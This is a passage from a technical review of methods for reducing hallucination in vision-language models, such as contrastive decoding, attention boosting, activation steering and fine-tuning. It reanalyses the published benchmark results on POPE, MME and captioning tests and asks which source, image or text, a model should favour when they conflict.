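Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, VCD raised accuracy for every model on every split, by up to 5.8 percentage points. They presented this as a reduction in hallucination, but accuracy also rises when a model misses fewer objects. The table therefore adds false-yes rates for the adversarial questions on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. These rates are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

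| Model | Accuracy (%) | Real objects affirmed (%) | Absent objects affirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL became more accurate but also hallucinated more often. They answered "yes" more often, and the additional real objects they identified outnumbered the additional false ones. Only InstructBLIP showed the improvement that the method is meant to produce.

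Leng and colleagues also compared VCD with a weak baseline, sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. A model that gives "no" a probability of 90% will still answer "yes" one time in ten. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, which makes more sense for a yes-no question. In their supplement, VCD with greedy decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.5%, about a third of the gain with sampling. The model's false-yes rate also rose, from 2.1% to 7.6%.

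Another result in the supplement suggests how much the filter contributes. On the perception questions of MME, a broad test of visual skills, LLaVA-1.5 with VCD scored 1,299 without the filter, 1,341 at β = 0.1 and 1,474 at β = 0.5. A stricter filter leaves fewer words to choose from, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, later measured 1,475 for the same model with greedy decoding and no contrast.

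### Matching the gains without a contrast

Yin and colleagues argue that VCD and similar methods don't mitigate hallucination. They attribute the gains on POPE to a shift towards answering "yes" and to a filter that makes sampling nearly greedy.

They trace the shift to the weakened run. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the clean image and 28.2% with the noisy one, although "yes" was correct for half the questions. Subtracting the noisy run, which leans towards "no", pushes the result towards "yes". This is a problem for the theory behind VCD, in which noise brings out the prior's false objects. If a picture is too noisy to show a fork, the model has a reason to say there is no fork, so its answer isn't a clean measure of the prior. Noise could still encourage false objects in free descriptions, where the model has to name something.

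Whether the shift helps depends on how often the model already says "yes". VCD raised the share of "yes" answers on the random COCO questions to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose. On adversarial questions from GQA, another collection of photographs, the model already said "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

As controls, Yin and colleagues built two crude methods that work without a second run. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under greedy decoding, with false-yes rates calculated from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

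| Method | Random: accuracy (%) | Random: false yes (%) | Adversarial: accuracy (%) | Adversarial: false yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 9.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 7.8 | 81.9 | 21.2 |
| SID | 87.9 | 4.5 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Request to say "yes" | 87.6 | 2.6 | 83.7 | 10.3 |
| Near ties become "yes" | 89.6 | 4.6 | 83.6 | 16.5 |

Answering "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" were nearly tied gave higher accuracy and fewer false objects than visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on both sets. On the adversarial questions, VCD wrongly answered "yes" more than twice as often as greedy decoding.

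To isolate the filter's effect, Yin and colleagues sampled answers with the filter but no contrast. In one example, the model gives the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would sometimes produce "yes", but the filter removes it because it has less than a tenth of the probability of "no". On GQA's adversarial questions, the filter alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%.

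However, their claim that the filter accounts for nearly all the gains is too broad. On the random COCO questions, the filter contributed only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. Much of the rest probably came from the shift towards "yes".

The method also made results worse on tasks where a shift towards "yes" can't help. Under greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's perception questions from 1,475 to 1,390. It raised the share of captions with at least one invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

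### Does the contrast tell real objects from invented ones?

A crude control can match VCD's accuracy without changing the same answers, so researchers have to check how the contrast affects individual questions to show that it carries no useful information. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. For the questions that the model answered with "yes", 257 of them wrongly, they measured how far each method moved the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

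A useful contrast would push the wrong answers away from "yes" and leave the right ones unchanged. VCD pushed both towards "yes" by almost the same amount, 3.32 for the wrong answers and 3.60 for the right ones. It moved 96.5% of the hallucinations in the wrong direction. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, VCD was less favourable to the wrong one with probability 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The probability was 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID.

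Bendre and colleagues conclude that none of the three contrasts is related to hallucination. That fits VCD but is too strong for SID and ICD, which did better than chance. The researchers point out that hallucination accounts for under 3% of the variation in any method's push, but only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, so this percentage would be low even for a contrast that carries some signal. A contrast with a weak signal can still be useless in practice. SID, for example, usually strengthened wrong answers, pushing them towards "yes" by 1.61 on average.

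To test whether the contrast has to vary between questions, they replaced it in their other control with a single number added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The best constant, about 0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.9% for SID and 85.0% for VCD and ICD. That accuracy is slightly inflated because they chose the constant on the test questions. But applying VCD's own average shift equally to every question still gave 86.5%, so the variation in VCD's shift between questions lowered its accuracy.

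Bendre and colleagues also tested two newer models on captioning. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one invented object. Every row except greedy decoding uses sampling, and VCD and SID include the filter at β = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
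| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The filter alone beat VCD every time, so the contrast seems to have undone much of the filter's benefit. Replacing VCD's adjustments with random numbers of similar size also improved LLaVA's score, from 57.2% to 51.4%.

Bendre and colleagues found that the contrast raised the scores of most invented objects in the finished captions, but this is a weaker part of the case against the method. The sample includes only words that had already been chosen, so it favours words whose scores the contrast had raised. A rise is also harmless if the real objects' scores rise more, as the condition from Chen and colleagues shows. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones on average in all three models. In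 LLaVA, it added 0.51 to the scores of real objects and subtracted 0.19 from those of invented ones. VCD changed the scores of both kinds by almost the same amount.

### A partial defence

Chen and colleagues also found that the methods differ. They turned the filter off and gave models 2,000 photographs, each with five objects to choose from, only one of which was in the picture. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% without a contrast. The first column gives the share of questions on which the contrast favoured the object in the picture over the average absent one.

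| Method | Contrast favours the real object (%) | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD lowered accuracy on these single-answer questions in all four models tested, while SID and AvisC raised it in all four. ICD raised accuracy in the two LLaVA models and lowered it in the two InstructBLIP models. Increasing α magnifies the contrast's effect, which explains why doing so helped ICD and AvisC but hurt VCD. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, and a stronger contrast lowered its accuracy.

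These results count against the view that no contrast helps models follow the image. But the comparison uses sampling, so it is open to Yin and colleagues' objection. If the right option's logit is 1 higher than that of its only serious rival, sampling picks it 73% of the time. Doubling every logit raises this to 88% by making sampling more like greedy decoding, without adding any information about the image. A contrast that widens existing leads would have the same effect.

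The same problem affects AvisC's result on POPE, where it reduced both missed objects and false "yes" answers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as genuine mitigation. But in Leng and colleagues' supplement, switching from sampling to greedy decoding also reduced both kinds of error. Adding greedy decoding to the comparison would show how much of AvisC's gain remains.

Methods that did well on multiple-choice questions didn't reliably reduce hallucination in descriptions either. On the captioning part of AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, SID lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination score from 46.4 to 39.0, and ICD lowered it to 40.2 (lower is better). VCD left the score unchanged, and AvisC, which had led on the multiple-choice questions, raised it to 48.0.

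Caption scores can change for indirect reasons, though. All the contrastive methods that Chen and colleagues checked made LLaVA's captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they inserted a sentence full of colour words but no new objects before letting the model continue. The share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20.0% to 31.7% because the model named more objects, while the share of invented objects among all objects mentioned hardly changed (23.7% to 24.1%).

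*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026), a new variant, uses selected attention heads to find the part of the picture relevant to the question, builds the second image around that part, and directs both runs towards the same evidence. This addresses a weakness of VCD, which adds noise to the whole picture even when the question concerns only part of it.

### Few tests use real conflicts

Most of these benchmarks use ordinary photographs, where the prior is usually right, so they don't test whether contrastive decoding helps when the image contradicts it. Leng and colleagues' black banana example shows how noise affects the model's probabilities, not whether VCD corrects the answer. Their paper also includes one unusual scene, a man ironing on the back of a taxi, which the model described better with VCD, but one example is weak evidence.

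*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Vision-Language Models*, a small study by Zhou, Li and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to make models follow the image using contrastive decoding. They collected pictures from the internet that contradict common sense, generated others with DALL·E 3, and tested eight VLMs on questions about them. They report that contrastive decoding resolved the conflicts in LLaVA-1.5. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures or comparison with greedy decoding, and a result from one older model on a small dataset is weak evidence for a general claim.

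When a caption calls a blue strawberry green, both runs include the caption, so under the additive rule its evidence counts once and the image evidence counts twice. Contrastive decoding might therefore counter false claims in the prompt as well as priors, provided that the model has read the colour correctly.

Contrastive decoding helps less with miscounted legs. If the language model never extracts the fifth leg from the image tokens, there is no evidence for "five" to amplify, and the noisy run hides the other four legs too. The method could also make some answers worse. Models shown a blue strawberry already tend to answer "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are, and doubling the image evidence would push them further from the right answer. A fair test would ask the same model what colour the pictured object is and what colour such objects usually are, using altered and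 unaltered pictures and greedy decoding throughout. It would count the answers that contrastive decoding makes wrong as well as those it corrects.

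## Do changes to attention, activations or training work better?

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's output scores after it has processed the image and text. Other methods act earlier, by increasing attention to the image, shifting the model's activations in one direction or retraining the model. Some have larger effects than contrastive decoding, but most favour the same source, image or text, whether or not it is right.

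### Raising the attention to image tokens

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, took captions that contained an invented object, removed the picture, and gave the models only the words before that object. The models often wrote the same invented object again. The paper's remedy, PAI, makes the model attend more to the picture as it writes.

An attention head gives each token a raw score, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. For each new word, PAI changes the raw score *a* of every image token to

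*a*′ = *a* + α|*a*|.

With α = 0.5, an image token's score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies its weight relative to the text tokens by e, or about 2.7. A score of −2 becomes −1, so an image patch that the head had mostly ignored gets the same boost. Liu and colleagues argue that heads with low attention to the image receive less intervention, but only scores near zero are changed less.

PAI also subtracts a small part of the scores from a run without the image, so it is partly a contrastive method. The subtraction seems to matter little in LLaVA-1.5. With it and a weak boost (α = 0.1), 47.4% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 46.2% for the unmodified model. Stronger boosts had a much larger effect.

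| α | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects among those mentioned (%) | Real objects named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 13.8 | 68 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 47 |

The last column is an estimate from the published F1 scores, assuming that they count objects the same way as the column before it. At α = 0.5, the model names slightly fewer real objects, but the drop is too small to explain why invented ones fall by half. At 0.6 it leaves out more than half of the real objects, and at 0.7 the output was so poor that the researchers stopped the test. The best setting varies by model. The researchers used 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which left out many real objects at 0.5.

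PAI, unlike VCD, improves on greedy decoding. In the main test, 46.6% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object under greedy decoding. Adding PAI cut this to 24.8%, while VCD with sampling gave 51.8%. PAI helped less with short answers. It raised LLaVA's accuracy on single POPE questions by about one point and did not noticeably improve its answers to questions about comparisons or spatial relations.

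PAI can also make descriptions repetitive. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) gives an example in which consecutive sentences keep mentioning the same boats in a harbour.

Later methods are designed to be more selective. *PAINT* (2025) argues that PAI can amplify noise because it boosts every image token by the same factor. PAINT instead distinguishes tokens that carry local detail from tokens that summarise the whole picture. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinate when they focus too much on either the text or the image, and its method, TVAI, is designed to balance the two. If this is right, a fixed boost to the image will correct some hallucinations and cause others.

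### Steering towards either source

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Vision Ratio, steer models toward either the image or the text. Their test set has 2,000 conflicts across eight tasks. In one example, a picture shows a girl playing tennis while a passage says she is dribbling a soccer ball.

The steering direction *u* is an average difference between pairs of runs at a chosen layer, as in Golovanevsky and colleagues' method. Here the two runs share a question, but one has an instruction to answer from the text and the other an instruction to answer from the image. Zhang and colleagues scale *u* by

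*w* = average of ‖*x*‖ / ‖*u*‖,

where *x* is the model's own vector at that layer. The steering vector *wu* is therefore as long as a typical activation, which makes it a large change. They add it at one layer as the model writes to favour the text, or subtract it to favour the image.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the desired source. "Best prompt" is the best result from an instruction, step-by-step reasoning or four worked examples.

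| Model | Desired source | Unmodified | Instruction | Best prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4 | 37.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 42.8 |

Steering beat the best prompt by 14 points for Qwen2-VL but by only 3 to 5 points for the others. LLaVA-OneVision's gain is uncertain because the paper's full results list the unmodified model's score as 20.9%, not 37.5%.

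For some models, an instruction is enough. Telling InternVL3-14B to use the image raised its share of image-based answers from 45.8% to 88.2%. The same kind of instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's share only from 7.2% to 16.0% and didn't help Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Steering would be most useful for models that don't follow such instructions, but it works only on models that respond to them, because the steering direction comes from the difference between the two instructions. Steering failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B for this reason.

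Steering adds almost no time (2.00 seconds per answer instead of 1.99), but the strength has to suit the model. Doubling it cut LLaVA-OneVision's score from 57.1% to 3.9% by damaging its ability to produce language. Qwen2.5-VL did best at 1.5 times the normal strength.

The method carried over only partly to PhD, a benchmark that pairs pictures with misleading text. Qwen2-VL's accuracy tripled but reached only 18.4%. Most of the gain came from questions about objects, where accuracy rose from 8.0% to 51.5%. Its score on attributes didn't change, and its counting score fell from 6.0% to 5.0%.

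### Training on conflicts and on pairs

Training can change a model's preference without any intervention when it answers. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, some with text that contradicted the image, and got a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained three models against their original preferences, and those preferences shifted further when more of the examples contained conflicts.

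Another approach trains models on pairs of good and bad examples that differ in either the image or the text. Xu and colleagues got a larger gain on POPE when the bad examples had altered images than when they had altered text. But POPE contains no deliberate conflicts between image and text, so this result doesn't show that training on image pairs would make a model reject a false caption.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, trace text dominance to how attention compares tokens. An attention head scores each earlier token as *q*·*k*/√*d*, where *q* is the current token's query vector, *k* is the earlier token's key vector and *d* is the dimension of both vectors. The same matrix produces the keys for image and text tokens, but the two kinds of key form separate clusters. Queries come from a language model trained mostly on text, so the researchers argue that these queries match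 text keys better and draw attention away from the image.

The separation between image and text keys was measured with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In the first layer, MMD was 0.57 to 0.95 between image and text keys and at most 0.09 between two sets of keys of the same kind. The separation is clear, but it doesn't show that text keys get higher attention scores, because a query can match two distant clusters equally well.

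The measure also ranks models inconsistently. On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 had a larger gap than Qwen2.5-VL in the first layer (0.94 against 0.57) but a smaller one in another early-layer measurement (0.51 against 0.93). The gap therefore can't easily explain why LLaVA-1.5 follows text much more often.

MaLoRA builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. It gives image and text tokens separate additions when computing keys, and a small network decides how much of each to use. The training loss has four parts:

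*L* = task error + λ₁ × MMD + λ₂ × distortion + λ₃ × gate error.

The second term brings the two clusters together, the third preserves the relations among the image keys, and the fourth trains the gate to distinguish image tokens from text tokens.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a range of benchmarks. MaLoRA matched or beat ordinary LoRA on all of them, though often by very little. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 5.2 points on DynaMath, a visual maths test, and 0.3 on DocVQA. Its reported 75.0% on MMStar, a general test, came from the best of 27 settings compared on that benchmark. The settings averaged 73.0%, still above LoRA's 70.3%.

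The results don't clearly support the explanation based on keys. On WeMath, another visual maths test, adding only the MMD term raised Qwen3-VL's score by 0.06 points over LoRA, while adding only the gate term raised it by 1.78. In LLaVA-1.5, the two terms helped about equally. Processing image and text tokens separately may therefore matter as much as bringing their keys together.

MaLoRA beat LoRA by 0.4 to 2.8 points on a test that added irrelevant text to the question. This was the closest test to a conflict between image and text, but the added text did not contradict the image. Training steps were 11% slower than with LoRA, and a 20-token answer took 31% longer than with the original model, although that percentage should shrink for longer answers.

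### Changing the information in the tokens

More attention can't help if the image tokens contain too little information. Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026), in *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models*, therefore change the tokens before they enter the language model. Their method, MoIR, looks for weak channels, meaning positions in the token vectors that seem to carry little information. It gives channel *d* the score

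S_d = Σᵢ σᵢ² vᵢ,d²,

where σᵢ and vᵢ come from a singular value decomposition of the tokens, a way of splitting them into their main directions. This sum equals the total of the squared values in channel *d*. A channel with the same large value in every token would therefore count as highly informative, even though it distinguishes nothing.

MoIR takes the weakest 10% of channels in each source and mixes in values from the same channels of the other source. The mix starts at half and half, and training adjusts the proportions.

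Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons with images and text and fell in the other four. It rose in all three comparisons on video questions, once from 42.9% to 100%, but that test appears to have had only about 20 questions, judging by the percentages.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the pictures with noise and counted how many answers stayed the same.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With MoIR (%) |
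|---|---|---|
| Need the picture | 57.8 | 25.2 |
| Don't need the picture | 69.3 | 37.0 |

The MoIR paper interprets the drop as less reliance on language. But the two rows fell by almost the same amount, and answers to questions that don't need the picture should have stayed the same. MoIR seems to make the model more sensitive to the image even when the image is irrelevant. None of these tests set an image against a contradictory text.

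### When the retrieved text should win

Some systems answer questions about a picture, such as when a tower was built, by searching a database for relevant text. This text may be more reliable than the model's memory. An, Nie and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* that LLaVA often ignored the retrieved text. The model answered 39.2% of questions correctly from memory, and only 65.5% when the text contained the right answer.

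The KCM method makes three changes without training. It reduces attention to the image in heads that favour the image and increases attention to the retrieved text in heads that favour the text. It randomly switches off some MLP neurons in the most active layers to weaken stored knowledge. It also adds scores computed at the positions of the retrieved text to the model's final scores. Accuracy with the correct text rose to 71.2%.

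KCM then combines the modified run with an ordinary run that has no retrieved text:

final scores = (1 + H_p) × scores with text + (1 + H_c) × scores from memory.

H_p is the entropy of the run from memory, and H_c is the entropy of the run with text. If memory is uncertain (H_p = 1.5) and the text gives a clear answer (H_c = 0.5), the text run gets a weight of 2.5 and the memory run 1.5. Neither weight can fall below 1, so KCM always uses both sources.

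On a large set of open-ended questions, KCM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 19.8% to 23.6%, while VCD reached 22.2%. Most answers were still wrong.

PAI and KCM change attention to the image in opposite directions, though both are meant to reduce reliance on stored knowledge. An and colleagues treat attention to the image as the route by which the model retrieves facts about what it shows. But the model also needs the image to identify the object the question is about. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) reports that useful retrieved text can draw attention away from the relevant part of the picture, so that models fail on questions they had answered correctly without the text. Its method, MAD-RAG, uses two versions of the question to separate reading the picture from using the text, and mixes the attention patterns from the two versions. The paper reports maximum gains of 4.8 to 9.2 points over ordinary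 retrieval on three benchmarks.

### The remedies compared

Each result in the table comes from a different test, so the gains don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Conflict tested | Example result | Extra cost | Source favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Final scores | None planted | Captions with invented objects: 58.2% → 51.8% (sampling) | Second run for each word | Image |
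| PAI | Attention to the image, and final scores | None planted | Same measure: 46.6% → 24.8% (greedy) | Almost none, according to its paper | Image |
| Head reweighting | Attention in 40 heads | Odd scene against stored knowledge | Usual answer preferred: 27% → 16% | No second run | Either, set in advance |
| Removing copying heads | Output of 3 to 10 heads | False count in the prompt | True count given: 46% → 78% | No second run | Image |
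| Preference steering | Activations at one layer | False passage in the prompt | Image's answer given: 15% → 48% | 0.01 seconds per answer | Either, set in advance |
| MaLoRA | Keys, through training | Irrelevant text | 0.4 to 2.8 points above LoRA | Training, and 31% more time for short answers | Image |
| MoIR | Tokens, through training | None planted | Accuracy rose in 5 of 9 image-text tests | Training | Neither by design |
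| KCM | Attention, neurons and final scores | Retrieved text against stored knowledge | Correct answers: 65.5% → 71.2% | Second run | Retrieved text, adjusted by uncertainty |

VCD needs only a model's scores. The other methods need access to its weights or activations, as does the steering vector that Golovanevsky and colleagues built for Visual CounterFact. Users of commercial models usually don't have either kind of access, so they can only use instructions.

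Removing attention heads and training on contradictory examples have produced the largest gains when the prompt contains false claims. But both can also weaken the influence of true text, such as a correct count or a user's correct opinion.

### Should a remedy always favour the image?

A method that always favours the image makes some answers worse, such as when the question asks what is usual but the picture shows something unusual. It also strengthens the mistake when someone has doctored the picture or the model has misread it.

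Sometimes the text is the better source. Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL towards the text when it was translating captions from English to Turkish, because the picture could lead it to add objects that the caption didn't mention. Steering raised its score for overlap with a reference translation to 10.2, compared with 9.45 when the model was given an instruction instead.

The additive rule suggests that raising attention to the image is roughly like increasing the weight on image evidence, while steering is roughly like adding a constant to *s*. For the blue strawberry whose caption says "green", weighted text evidence of 2.4 and image evidence of −2 give an *s* of 0.4. Multiplying the image's weight by 1.5 lowers *s* to −0.6, and so does adding a constant of −1. If the photograph were so dark that its evidence was only −0.2, the larger weight would lower *s* from 2.2 to 2.1, but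 the constant would lower it to 1.2. A larger weight therefore changes *s* less when the image shows little, though neither method checks whether the image evidence is right.

### Choosing a source or flagging the conflict

Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing which source to favour separately for each question. They damaged either the image or the text, so that only one was reliable. Then they removed each source in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They favoured the source whose removal caused the larger fall, which was the reliable one 85.3% of the time.

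| Accuracy (%) | Unmodified | Source chosen automatically | Reliable source known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.4 | 37.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.1 | 58.2 | 62.7 |

The automatic choice captured most of the possible gain. But the test measures which source influenced the answer, not which is true. Damaged text has little influence, so the method can rule it out. A clear, confidently worded false caption, however, may have more influence than the picture. KCM's entropy weights have the same weakness, since a false passage can make a model very certain.

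Pi and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a user's opinion was misleading or corrective. This came closer to judging the claim itself, but the model took much longer to answer.

When the input doesn't show which source is right, the model could report the disagreement. GPT-4o did this fairly well when Pezeshkpour and colleagues let it answer "mismatch", but Qwen2-VL-7B did not. For small models, a system could instead detect the conflict with a probe like the ones Hua and colleagues used on mismatched captions, and warn the user before answering. The probe would first need testing on realistic conflicts, because Hua and colleagues used simple captions that named the wrong object.
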